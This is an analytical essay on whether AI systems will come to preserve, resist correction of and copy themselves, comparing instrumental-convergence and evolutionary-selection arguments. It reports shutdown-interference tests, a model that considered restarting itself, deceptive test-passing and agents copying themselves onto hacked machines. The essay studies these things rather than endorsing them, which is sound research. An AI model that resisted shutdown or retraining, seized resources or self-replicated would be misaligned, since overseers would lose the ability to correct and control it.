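# Natural selection and instrumental convergence: two arguments that AI systems will come to preserve and copy themselves

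## Why would a machine try to survive or copy itself?

Writers on AI risk give two reasons why AI systems might come to preserve themselves, gather resources and spread, even if nobody builds them to do so. The argument from goals is that agents with very different goals have reason to stay in operation and gain resources, because both help with almost any goal. This overlap is usually called instrumental convergence. The argument from selection, which comes from evolutionary theory, is that AI systems with traits that get them kept and copied will become common, whatever their goals. People often conflate the two arguments, which reach similar conclusions from largely different premises.

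Both arguments are replies to a reassurance that the neuroscientist Tony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun offered in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and argue that it does not supply the goal. Animals have the goal of surviving because natural selection wired it into their nervous systems. AI systems never went through natural selection, they argue, so they need not have a survival instinct or a wish to dominate anyone.

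They supported this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies. Orangutans live mostly alone, and the females do not seek dominance, though males of both species fight over mates. Zador and LeCun inferred that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. That may well be right, but it supports only the part of their claim about dominance, since an orangutan with no interest in dominance still flees from a tiger. The part about survival rests entirely on the premise that AI systems have no evolutionary past.

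The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, sort the replies to that step into two kinds. Defenders of the argument from goals accept that AI systems did not evolve but deny that this matters. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, summarized a case he had been making since 2008: if a system's goal is to play good chess, and it plays no chess while it is off, then it should try to stop people from turning it off, even if it has no survival instinct.

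Defenders of the argument from selection reject the premise. People keep, copy and modify some AI systems and abandon others, and after enough rounds of this the traits that favour keeping and copying will be everywhere. Dan Hendrycks, an AI researcher, made this case at length in 2023. The evolutionary idea is much older than the idea of instrumental convergence. In 1863, Samuel Butler proposed in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that usefulness to people does among machines what natural selection does among animals and plants.

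### Final and instrumental goals

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve a final goal. A footnote in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filling out a tax return. Hardly anyone wants to do this for its own sake, but people who want to raise children, play the cello or get rich all do it, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way. If the government abolished tax returns, they would drop the goal without regret.

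It is harder to see survival as only a means to other goals, because most people also value their lives for their own sake. A designed system could lack that second kind of value. Bostrom granted this seven years before Zador and LeCun wrote, but held that such a system would still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, care about its survival as a means. So a machine with no survival instinct could still resist being shut down.

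Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, made the point to LeCun in a Facebook thread about the article, preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He described a toy Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent chooses actions, moves between states and collects rewards. The agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the agent off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human.

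Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 when the coffee arrives, and let *p* be the probability that the human switches the agent off before then. The agent's expected reward is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button. Pressing the button is therefore better for every *p* above zero, even though the objective includes nothing about survival, power or hostility.

LeCun answered that the robot loses its reason to stay on once it has delivered the coffee, and that instrumental goals are much weaker drives than hardwired ones. His main objection was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without safeguards, which he compared to building a car without brakes. Zador added that attacking humans is a poor plan for any robot that is not omnipotent, because humans retaliate.

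The toy model can represent a safeguard as a penalty *c* for disabling the human. Pressing the button then yields 1 − *c*, so the agent presses it only when *p* is larger than *c*. Russell doubted that people reliably write better objectives, though he did not dispute that better objectives give better behaviour. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook, his employer, stopped maximising clicks some years earlier, as evidence that companies can correct an objective. Russell replied that Facebook had needed to correct it because it had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

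The article argued that machines that did not evolve have no reason to protect themselves. By the end of the thread, LeCun was mostly defending a different claim, that competent designers will notice such reasons and outweigh them. This second claim may be true, but it is about engineering, and the absence of natural selection does not support it.

### Replicators and Lewontin's conditions

The argument from selection does not require a machine to have goals. Its basic term, "replicator", comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who introduced it in *The Selfish Gene* (1976). He later defined it as "anything in the universe of which copies are made", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) records. Genes are the standard example, but a photocopied page also qualifies. Dawkins narrowed this wide definition by distinguishing active replicators, which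 influence their own chances of being copied, from passive ones, which do not. A chain letter that promises bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain is active, because its wording affects how many people send it on. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of self-copying machinery, adopts the same distinction. Only active replicators matter for this argument, so "replicator" will mean those from here on.

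Dawkins identified three basic properties of replicators: longevity, fecundity (how many copies there are) and copy-fidelity (how exact they are). Longevity here refers to the survival of information. No particular stretch of DNA lasts very long, but the information in it persists by passing from one molecule to the next. A computer file persists in the same way when its owner copies it to a new disk and throws away the old one.

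Calling a gene "selfish" is a metaphor for this kind of persistence. It means that the gene is still around because its effects favoured its own copying, not that it wants anything. Different versions of a gene compete for the same place on a chromosome, and the versions whose effects lead to more copies displace the others.

A gene can spread by making the animal that carries it altruistic. Take a rare gene that leads a bird to give up its life whenever doing so saves three of its full siblings. Each sibling has an even chance of carrying the same gene, so each sacrifice destroys one copy and saves one and a half on average, and the gene spreads. So even if selection will act on AI systems, concluding that they will be selfish requires a further argument about what kind of behaviour gets copied.

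When does selection act at all? The evolutionary biologist Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's theory to three principles, now known as Lewontin's conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in fitness: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Retention: fitness is heritable, so that parents who contribute more to later generations tend to have offspring who also contribute more.

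While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin stressed that the theory requires no particular mechanism of inheritance, and he counted cultural inheritance alongside the genetic kind. The theory doesn't require scarcity either. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, selection is under way.

He also described a case without organisms. Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues mixed the building blocks of RNA with an enzyme that copies RNA, and added a single RNA molecule as a template. The enzyme sometimes made mistakes, and some of the resulting mutants were copied faster than the original. One mutant resisted a chemical that slows RNA synthesis. With the chemical present, the original doubled every 4.1 minutes and the mutant every 2.0. Starting from one molecule of each, with unlimited ingredients, the mutants would outnumber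 the originals by about 42,000 to one after an hour. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute. Nothing in the test tube was trying to do anything, and which trait spread depended on what the experimenters had added to the mixture.

Web browsers are a more familiar example, and closer to AI because people do the copying. Browsers differed in speed, security and features. Each release kept most of the code of the one before, and companies imitated one another's tabs and pop-up blockers. Users installed some browsers far more often than others, so those browsers had higher fitness, which here means only the rate at which a variant is kept or copied compared with other variants. Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in 2022 and now builds its successor, Edge, on the same underlying code as Google's Chrome.

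Web browsers gained tabs and pop-up blockers through a process that counts as selection by Lewontin's standard. His conditions imply that some traits will spread, but which ones spread depends on who or what keeps and copies the programs.

### Three meanings of "self-propagating"

Talk of "self-propagating" AI runs together three things that need separate explanations.

In the mildest case, people copy a system because it is useful. A company installs a language model on thousands of servers because customers pay for it, and rival companies imitate its design. This is not strictly self-propagation, since the system contributes to the copying only by working well. The argument from selection easily explains this case, with usefulness as the main source of fitness. The argument from goals does not apply, because people would copy the system just the same if it had no goals.

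A computer virus causes itself to be copied, but it doesn't aim to. Its code includes instructions that write the same code into other programs, and the computer carries out those instructions when an infected program runs. The virus depends on the computer for this, just as genes, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, replicate only with the aid of highly complicated molecular machinery. A virus still counts as self-copying because its own instructions start the process.

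The argument from goals cannot explain why computer viruses copy themselves, because viruses have no goals. The argument from selection can explain why fast-spreading viruses are common, but it applies less well than one might expect. Boudry and Friederich class most computer viruses as a marginal case of Darwinian evolution, because they reproduce at different rates but have no source of mutation or recombination. If every copy is exact, selection can change how common each existing virus is, but it cannot produce better ones step by step.

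The remaining case is a system that copies itself as part of a plan. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) imagined a chess robot whose only goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Copies in several places would protect that goal by making the loss of any one matter less. He thought the robot would still guard the original, since it could be surer of its own commitment to the goal than of the copies'. Planned copying is the case that the argument from goals explains best, and the argument would apply even to the first such robot ever built, which would have no ancestors or rivals.

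Selection can explain how plans to survive or make copies would spread, but not why that first robot would make one. If some systems make such plans, their copies do the same, and they leave more copies than systems that don't, then planners will become common. This is true whether the habit began as sound reasoning about chess or as an accident of training.

The mildest case and the planned one can also be hard to tell apart in practice. A system that wanted more copies of itself might see that the easiest way to get them is to be so useful that people make them. To its users, it would look the same as a popular product that had no such plan.

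## The argument from goals, from 2008

In a ten-minute talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) argued that even a robot built only to play chess would fight attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. He was taking up a remark by Ron Arkin, who had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of his listeners might wish he were discussing chess machines.

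### Omohundro's chess robot

The argument starts from a minimal definition of intelligence. An intelligent system tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it, whether engineers built it from neural networks or theorem provers.

The chess robot resists being switched off because it cannot win games while it is off. It seeks resources because more space, time, energy and matter would help it play more or better. Its goal gives no weight to the people who already own these resources or to anyone hurt while the robot acquires them. In his 2013 post, Omohundro gave computing power, chess books and chess tutors as examples of such resources, and bank robbery as one way to pay for them.

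In the talk he predicted copying but did not derive it. The 2013 post argues that the robot would copy itself because scattered copies protect against loss. It adds that proxies, separate agents that the robot builds to pursue its goal, would give the same protection. Several copies might also achieve more than one copy could, depending on the exact wording of the goal.

The robot would also protect its goal. If someone tried to make it play checkers as well, it would resist, because it would then play less chess. One exception is a system facing destruction, which may accept a new goal that keeps part of the old one.

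Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, called these behaviours drives because they are "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". By that definition, designers can remove them, but he doubted that they could do it with barriers that leave the goal unchanged. In the talk, he gave the example of a capable system that would treat any barrier to self-modification as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it a revulsion against editing its own code, it might build another agent to do the editing. He proposed putting other people's interests into the goal and backing this up with laws and enforcement.

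Omohundro argued that real systems would pursue goals this consistently because inconsistent preferences harm the agent that has them. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, wasting time and energy, and others can exploit it. He expected self-improving systems to find and remove such faults in themselves. Bostrom was less sure that agents would remove inconsistent beliefs, because an agent that does not expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by keeping some and saves the effort of correcting them.

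### Bostrom's version

The 2007 paper attributes the drives to sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design". Bostrom's thesis of instrumental convergence is more cautious. He held that certain instrumental goals raise an agent's chances of success for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. This allows for exceptions when an agent has unusual goals, when the situation makes the usual instrumental goals unhelpful, or when the agent doesn't recognize that they would help. He thought more intelligent agents would be more likely to recognize this. He also warned that we can know an agent's instrumental goals without knowing how it will pursue them.

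His reason for self-preservation applies to any agent whose final goal extends some way into the future, because in many scenarios such an agent can do more for its goal if it is still around. It does not give an agent a reason to survive beyond the period its goal covers.

Goal-content integrity is an agent's instrumental reason to keep its final goals from changing. An agent is more likely to work towards a goal next year if it still has that goal then, so it has a reason now to stop anyone from changing the goal. This reason does not apply to instrumental goals, which a sensible agent revises whenever it learns something relevant.

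Bostrom considered goal-content integrity more fundamental, in a sense, than survival. This sounds odd to people because they usually value survival for its own sake and cannot duplicate themselves. Software can move to new hardware or copy itself exactly, so losing one copy may do very little harm to its goal.

If an agent runs on two servers and an operator deletes one copy, the other carries on with the same work. If the operator instead retrains both copies to pursue a different goal, both survive but neither pursues the original one. The argument from goals predicts much more resistance to the retraining than to the deletion. So a system that lets people switch off one copy may still resist changes to its goals.

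Other reasons can outweigh even goal-content integrity. An agent might adopt a final goal of honouring its commitments, and let others verify this, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. It might also discard part of a complicated goal if storing that part takes more resources than it is likely to be worth.

Bostrom argued that resources are useful for so many goals because mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything, including backup systems and defences. His most literal example of self-propagation is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that repairs itself and builds copies of itself from materials it finds. An agent would need to build and launch only one successful probe, and that probe's descendants could gradually colonise much of the observable universe.

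Since gathering distant resources takes so little effort, even a small gain can justify it. An agent that cared only about its home planet could still use those resources to compute better plans for the planet and to defend it. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might keep gathering resources to check its count, if it had nothing better to do and the checks used up nothing it valued.

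He made this prediction of unlimited expansion mainly about a singleton, a single agent with no serious rivals. Expansion may not be worthwhile for agents without cheap space technology, and an agent that starts late may find that competitors have already taken everything within reach.

### When copying pays

Whether an agent gains by copying itself depends heavily on the numbers, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent values getting one unit of work done each day for *T* days, and does not mind whether it or a copy does the work. There is a 20% chance that someone shuts it down before it starts. It can make a safe copy first, but loses five days' work by doing so.

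Without a copy, the expected amount of work is 0.8*T*. With a copy, the work continues whatever happens to the original, so the expected amount is *T* − 5. Copying gives more expected work when *T* − 5 > 0.8*T*, or *T* > 25.

| Length of project | Expected work without a copy | Work with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 8 | 5 |
| 25 days | 20 | 20 |
| 100 days | 80 | 95 |

The agent has the same kind of goal and faces the same danger in every row, but only the long project gives it a reason to copy itself. If the chance of shutdown were 1%, the agent would have that reason only if the project lasted more than 500 days.

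The agent must also anticipate the shutdown and know that it can make a copy. Otherwise it starts work without one and risks being shut down. It needs some confidence that the copy will keep to the goal. If there is only an even chance of that, and an unfaithful copy does nothing useful, the threshold rises from 25 days to 45. Finally, copying has to be the best means available. If the agent could remove the danger by spending half a day persuading its operator to wait, it should do that instead, however long the project.

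Finally, the agent's goals and rules must not prevent it from copying itself. If it values only the work it does itself, a copy is worthless to it. A strict rule against copying rules it out however long the project is. A dislike of copying only raises the project length at which copying is worthwhile. An agent that counts making a copy as equivalent to losing another twenty days' work will still do it for projects longer than 125 days.

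### A formal model of taking resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a version of the argument about resources. Their model universe consists of separate regions. The agent's actions in each region can consume or produce resources, and it can use resources from one region for actions in another. Its score is the sum of the values it assigns to the final states of the regions.

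The agent may not care about the state of some region, perhaps the one where people live. If it can extract resources there without a net loss, and those resources make possible a better plan for the other regions than any it could carry out without them, then every optimal strategy extracts resources from that region.

An agent that cares only a little about the region will still take its resources if they help enough elsewhere. Suppose the agent's best plan without those resources scores 100 elsewhere, and a plan that uses them scores 130. The agent will take them unless the state of the region can change its score by at least 30.

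They illustrated this with a universe made of bits. An agent whose goal is to have as many ones as possible outside a certain region can burn a bit inside that region to get a unit of energy, then use the energy to turn a zero outside it into a one. If there are enough zeros outside, the agent burns every bit in the region, or all but one.

The proofs are simple, as Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledged, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. The model assumes that the agent always finds the best possible strategy, which no real system can do. It also handles self-preservation awkwardly, because the agent stands outside the universe it acts on. The model can represent the agent's death by removing all its useful actions when some region enters a certain state, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares considered this rather ad hoc. The theorems therefore support the claim about resources much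 better than the claim about survival, and they do not cover copying.

### From useful to likely

Bostrom infers what an agent is likely to do from what would help it. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes that inference. He notes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but that he is not at all likely to try to become one, because of the time it would take and the chance of failure. Similarly, in the ten-day project above, a copy would be useful if it took no time to make, but it is not worth making if it takes five days.

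He imagines drawing an agent's desires at random from all possible desires, to find out what follows from rationality alone. The draw favours no outcome in advance, and how much the agent values one outcome is independent of how much it values another. He proves that in a one-off choice between two options, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either.

In more complicated choices, the agent is biased towards options that leave less to chance and options that lead to further choices. In many cases it is also biased towards keeping its present desires, which supports goal-content integrity. But Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

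A preference for further choices can even be dangerous to the agent. Suppose it can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same decision again. Roulette leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is more likely to play.

A commenter objected that none of Gallow's decisions include anything like gathering resources for later use. The commenter expected that in a world with a million time steps and tools that increase an agent's control, most random goals would favour getting the tools early. Gallow answered that there are more plans of this kind, which favours them, but they also leave more to chance, which counts against them. He did not know which effect would be larger.

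A better reply is to reject Gallow's assumption that an agent's values are drawn at random. Under that assumption, learning that an agent places a high value on eighty days of work tells us nothing about the value it places on ninety-five. For the agent in the copying example, and for systems that people train to get more done, the two values are related. If more work is better and the project is long, staying in operation helps. However, this reply requires knowing quite a lot about an agent's final goals, whereas Bostrom hoped to predict some of a superintelligence's behaviour while knowing virtually nothing about them.

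Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a similar middle position. He finds some truth in instrumental convergence but doubts its value for prediction, because we cannot always rank an agent's options by power without knowing the agent's goals. He thinks the idea is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

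Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, focuses on the step from seeking some power to seeking enough to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument for catastrophe has to show that AI systems will lack such scruples or override them.

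He also criticises theorems that Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. In their simplest example, an agent can enter either of two rooms, each leading to several further states, or a shutdown state that it can never leave. If the rewards are swapped among the states in different ways, the highest reward is more often in a state reached through one of the rooms than in shutdown. In this sense, the agent does best by avoiding shutdown under most reward functions.

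Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same method of counting reward functions favours entering it. Then either people can neutralise dangerous agents by telling them about Dreamland, or counting reward functions is a poor guide to what agents will do.

This objection doesn't defeat the copying example, because an agent that values work in the outside world gets none of it done in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has. The objection weakens only arguments that count all possible goals, and the best reply to Gallow no longer depends on such counting. Thorstad's point about scruples is harder to answer. An agent may have a reason to avoid shutdown and a stronger reason not to act on it, and I see no general argument that settles the matter.

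 Which reason wins in a real system is a matter for experiment.

Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up the research, and the model refused on moral grounds. That is mildly reassuring, but an answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a model will do during a task.

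### A shutdown test on language models

In 2025, Palisade Research tested what language models do when a shutdown would interrupt their work. According to BlueDot, which later published a small rerun of the test, a model works in an isolated computer environment and has to solve a short series of arithmetic problems. After a few problems, a warning appears that the machine will shut down when the model asks for the next one. The model can let this happen and leave the task unfinished, or interfere with the shutdown and carry on.

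In one version, the model received instructions in advance to allow a shutdown even if it had not finished. OpenAI's o4-mini still interfered in 23.4% of about 1,000 runs.

Researchers at Google DeepMind argued that ambiguous instructions explained this better than self-preservation did. The model had been told to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown, but not clearly told which took priority. In a one-week BlueDot project in December 2025, a participant tested o4-mini 100 times under each of two wordings. Under Palisade's wording, the model interfered in about 15% of runs (95% confidence interval 8% to 22%). Under wording based on DeepMind's, which put shutdown above every other instruction, it never interfered. A true rate of 3% would still produce no cases in 100 runs about one time in twenty, so the new wording may not have eliminated the behaviour, but it clearly reduced it by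 a large amount.

The results fit means-end reasoning. A shutdown would stop the model from finishing its task, and the interference disappeared when the instructions gave shutdown priority over finishing. A strong desire to survive for its own sake should have been harder to remove. DeepMind's explanation is also closer to the argument from goals than it sounds, because ambiguity can explain why the model put the task first, and preventing the shutdown was then a means to finishing it.

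The arithmetic test is compatible with means-end reasoning but does not establish it, because the test recorded only whether the model interfered, and other processes could produce the same result. Training may have given the model a habit of removing whatever blocks a task, without any prediction of what a shutdown would do. The model may also have been imitating behavior in its training data. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into models that act to preserve one another, which may reflect patterns the models learned from human data.

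Newer systems still interfere with shutdowns in tests. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script* that Concordia AI, a Beijing laboratory, found that DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 40% of relevant cases without added safeguards. In a study by Thilo Hagendorff's team, 38% of AI agents did so, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *KI-Agenten sabotieren ihre eigene Abschaltung und sprechen von Mord* (2026). The tests differed, so these percentages do not show whether the behaviour is becoming more common.

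IT之家's *得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026) reports a case from ordinary use. An internal OpenAI model that was assisting a researcher read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut down its instance. It considered setting up an external job to restart itself, then dropped the idea. It saved handover notes, warned the researcher about the interruption and asked for a missing access key. Once it had the key, it completed the move to the new environment on its own.

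Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, did not count this as misalignment, but said that a model preparing for shutdown could make other incidents more serious. The episode is better evidence of means-end reasoning than the arithmetic test, because the model foresaw an interruption, considered one way around it and chose another that involved asking a person for help. The handover notes also fit Bostrom's point about software, since they would have helped the work continue even if that instance had stopped.

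## The argument from selection, from 2023

Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, begins with a chief executive who asks an AI assistant to draft emails. The assistant does this well, so it soon runs the inbox, then makes purchases from the company's accounts, then takes on open-ended jobs such as planning a marketing campaign. The executive checks its work less and less, and companies that are slower to delegate such work fall behind. Each company keeps whatever works best, without setting out to build a dangerous machine, and Hendrycks's argument is about what kind of machine remains after many rounds of this selection.

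### Selfishness without intent

The argument's premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development, stronger than the developers' intentions.

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish when it helps a system's own information to spread, often at the expense of others. Such behaviour requires no malice, intent or sentience. He gives the example of an AI that automates a task and leaves someone without a job. A spreadsheet program that replaced bookkeeping clerks would also be selfish by this definition, so the word covers much that few people would call dangerous. It even covers a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder, because the relatives it protects carry the same genes. For the same reason, he usually counts an AI as selfish if it helps other AIs but not people.

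He expects selection to favour such behaviour partly because scruples limit an agent's options. An agent ordered never to break the law will sometimes do worse at the same job than one ordered not to get caught. He also argues that the mechanisms biologists usually use to explain altruism give people little protection. Kin selection, which explains the self-sacrificing bird described earlier, depends on shared genes, and people share none with AI systems. Reciprocity lasts only as long as people have something to offer in return.

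To support the second premise, Hendrycks argues that AI meets each of Lewontin's conditions. AI systems will vary because companies, armies and private users will adapt them to their different needs. They will differ in fitness because people adopt the systems that serve them best and drop the others. Social media platforms, for instance, keep and refine the recommendation algorithms that hold users' attention and discontinue the rest.

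Retention looks harder to establish, since a company may train a new model from scratch, without a parent model. Hendrycks replies that retention requires only that each generation resemble the one before, whether through reproduction or some other means. Engineers reuse architectures, training data and training environments, and new systems can learn by imitating old ones.

If all this is right, some selection is certain, and Hendrycks concludes that only its strength is in question. He thinks the strength depends on how fast AI systems change, how many different ones there are and how hard their makers compete. But as with web browsers, the conditions for selection don't determine which traits will spread.

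### A model with two types

In the 2023 Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks, who put the probability of doom above 80%, had offered verbal arguments where a biologist or an economist would build a model. Cowen wanted such a model to account for people keeping and recommending the AIs that please them, and he doubted that many people want a ruthless assistant. He also wanted it to include principal-agent contracts, which tie an agent's reward to results when the employer cannot watch everything it does. If the AIs shirked completely, he argued, people might stop investing in them.

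Hendrycks imagines two AIs, one easy to deactivate and the other so entangled in daily operations that removing it is a nuisance. To model this example with illustrative figures, suppose that each month operators keep 90% of the easy type and 95% of the hard type, and that the two types otherwise grow equally fast. If there are 10,000 systems and 1% of them are of the hard type, operators keep 95 of the 100 hard systems and 8,910 of the 9,900 easy ones after one month. The hard type's share rises from 1% to 1.055% (95 of 9,005).

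The Price equation, a general description of how the average value of a trait changes, shows where this increase comes from. Let *z* be 1 for a hard system and 0 for an easy one, so that the mean of *z* is the hard type's share. Let *w* be fitness, here the fraction of a type that operators keep. Then:

(mean of *w*) × (change in the mean of *z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + mean of (*w* × Δ*z*)

The covariance measures how much the trait and fitness vary together. With two types, it equals the product of their shares and the difference in their fitness, or 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.000495. In the last term, Δ*z* is the change in the trait between a system and its successor, which is zero here because no system changes type. Dividing the covariance by the mean fitness of 0.9005 gives about 0.00055, so the share rises from 1% to 1.055%.

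This small increase compounds. The ratio of hard systems to easy ones grows by a factor of 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056, every month. For hard systems to make up half of the population, the ratio must rise from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes about 85 months, or seven years. If operators made the same choice every day, it would take 85 days. This is why Hendrycks cares more about the number of generations than the number of years. The size of the advantage matters just as much. If operators kept 90.5% of the hard type each month instead of 95%, reaching half would take almost seventy years.

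The last term of the equation matters when operators can alter systems as well as remove them. If they convert a little over 5% of the remaining hard systems to the easy type each month, this cancels the hard systems' advantage, and their share stays at 1%.

### Domestication

Suppose instead that operators dislike having a system they cannot easily switch off, and keep only 80% of the hard type. The covariance becomes 0.01 × 0.99 × (−0.10) = −0.00099, and the hard type's share falls to 0.89% in the first month. After 85 months, it would be less than one system in a million. Lewontin's conditions still hold, because the two types keep their traits from month to month and differ in fitness, but now the other type spreads.

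Boudry and Friederich base their reply to Hendrycks on this kind of reversal. They accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions, but regard these as a bare minimum. Following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they hold that a process can be more or less Darwinian in several respects, including how faithfully offspring inherit traits and how much success depends on an individual's own features. AI development is atypical. Companies borrow from their rivals, so lines of descent become tangled, and engineers can replace a whole design at once without waiting for small mutations to add up. Above all, people with some foresight decide which systems to keep.

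They compare this to domestication, in which people control which animals reproduce. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, often by killing aggressive ones or preventing them from breeding. Dogs are not related to us closely enough for kin selection to matter, but pleasing people has increased their fitness. Boudry and Friederich point out that domestication does not guarantee safety. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for how well they kill.

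Their main objection is that Hendrycks switches between two meanings of natural selection. He uses Lewontin's broad sense, which includes a breeder choosing between puppies, to argue that selection will act on AI. But his argument that selection will make AI selfish relies on what happens in the wild, where nobody chooses. Hendrycks had deliberately set this distinction aside, arguing that people under competitive pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices differ little from natural selection.

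The charge is fair, but human control does not settle the direction of selection either. The operators who keep 95% of the hard type decide for themselves whether to keep each system. Each is only avoiding an awkward interruption, and the hard type spreads as a side effect. Darwin called this kind of process unconscious selection, and Boudry and Friederich mention it as his intermediate case between deliberate breeding and natural selection. In the model, the direction of selection depends on whether operators notice the trait and mind it enough to act.

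Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that begin copying themselves without supervision. Such systems would have gone feral, like animals that escape human control and breed on their own. Given some source of variation, they could compete for computing power and money over many generations. Boudry and Friederich expect this to produce systems that seek dominance and aggressively resist being switched off. They add that very intelligent systems might instead plan their own development, in which case selection would not be blind even without people in charge.

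### Competition and deception

Hendrycks gives two reasons to doubt that people will select against dangerous traits. First, a company that would prefer a system it can switch off may still buy one it can't if its competitors have done so. Second, systems can pass tests without having the qualities the tests are meant to ensure. Volkswagen, for example, installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests, so regulators approved cars that polluted more on the road than in the tests.

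Both answers change the model in the same way. Suppose operators recognise some of the hard systems and are able to act against them. They keep 80% of those and 95% of the other hard systems. The two types are then equally fit overall when operators act against a third of the hard systems each month. If they act against fewer, the hard type spreads. If operators miss the same systems every month, those systems keep spreading at the original rate, whatever happens to the others.

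Boudry and Friederich answer the point about competition with the example of aviation. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers care about safety and governments regulate it. Security failures exposed by the 1988 Lockerbie bombing contributed to Pan Am's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI has far more uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well, but note that breeders selected successfully for centuries without knowing anything about DNA. The comparison works best for dangers that customers can see, such as plane crashes. A company may not discover that it depends on an AI system until it tries to remove it.

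Boudry and Friederich also reply that deception cannot explain where selfishness came from, because a system that hides its wish to survive so that people will not remove it must already have that wish. An argument that uses deception to explain the origin of selfishness therefore risks being circular. For the process to be Darwinian, selfishness would have to build up over many generations without designers ever responding effectively, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

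This rejoinder works against deliberate deception, but a system can pass a test it should fail without intending anything. Hendrycks mentions the green tree pit viper, which looks like a vine to the birds it eats. Vipers didn't need to plan this, because those that birds failed to notice presumably ate better and left more young. In the same way, if some faulty AI systems happen to behave better in tests than in use, testing will remove the other faulty systems and leave those. The rejoinder does show that Hendrycks needs to explain where the first such systems come from. The model has the same gap, because it assumes that 1% of systems are hard to deactivate at the start.

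### Tests of self-replication

AI systems can go feral only if they can copy themselves without help. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on *RepliBench*, 86 tasks covering the main abilities this requires. The models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication, but they succeeded at many of the tasks and were improving rapidly. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. UK AISI added that even a model that passed every task might not be able to carry out the whole process.

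In May 2026 Palisade Research, which had also run the shutdown test, reported that AI agents could break into other computers and set up working copies of themselves there. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the success rate rose within a year from about 5% with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 to 81% with Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers had instructed the agents to do this, so the result doesn't show whether they would be inclined to do it on their own.

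Retention is further complicated because Claude cannot access its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It instead installed a copy of Qwen, an open Chinese model, so whatever made Claude good at copying did not pass to the new system. Open models, which anyone can download, do not have this problem, and Qwen copied its own weights.

Anthropic published a study of open models in October 2026. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight machines of a simulated network in four of five trials. Smaller models could do individual steps but not the whole sequence, though Anthropic estimated that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year. Anthropic warned that such a replicator "would be challenging to shut down" (ABC News, *Anthropic warns AI models could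 soon copy themselves in small devices*, 2026).

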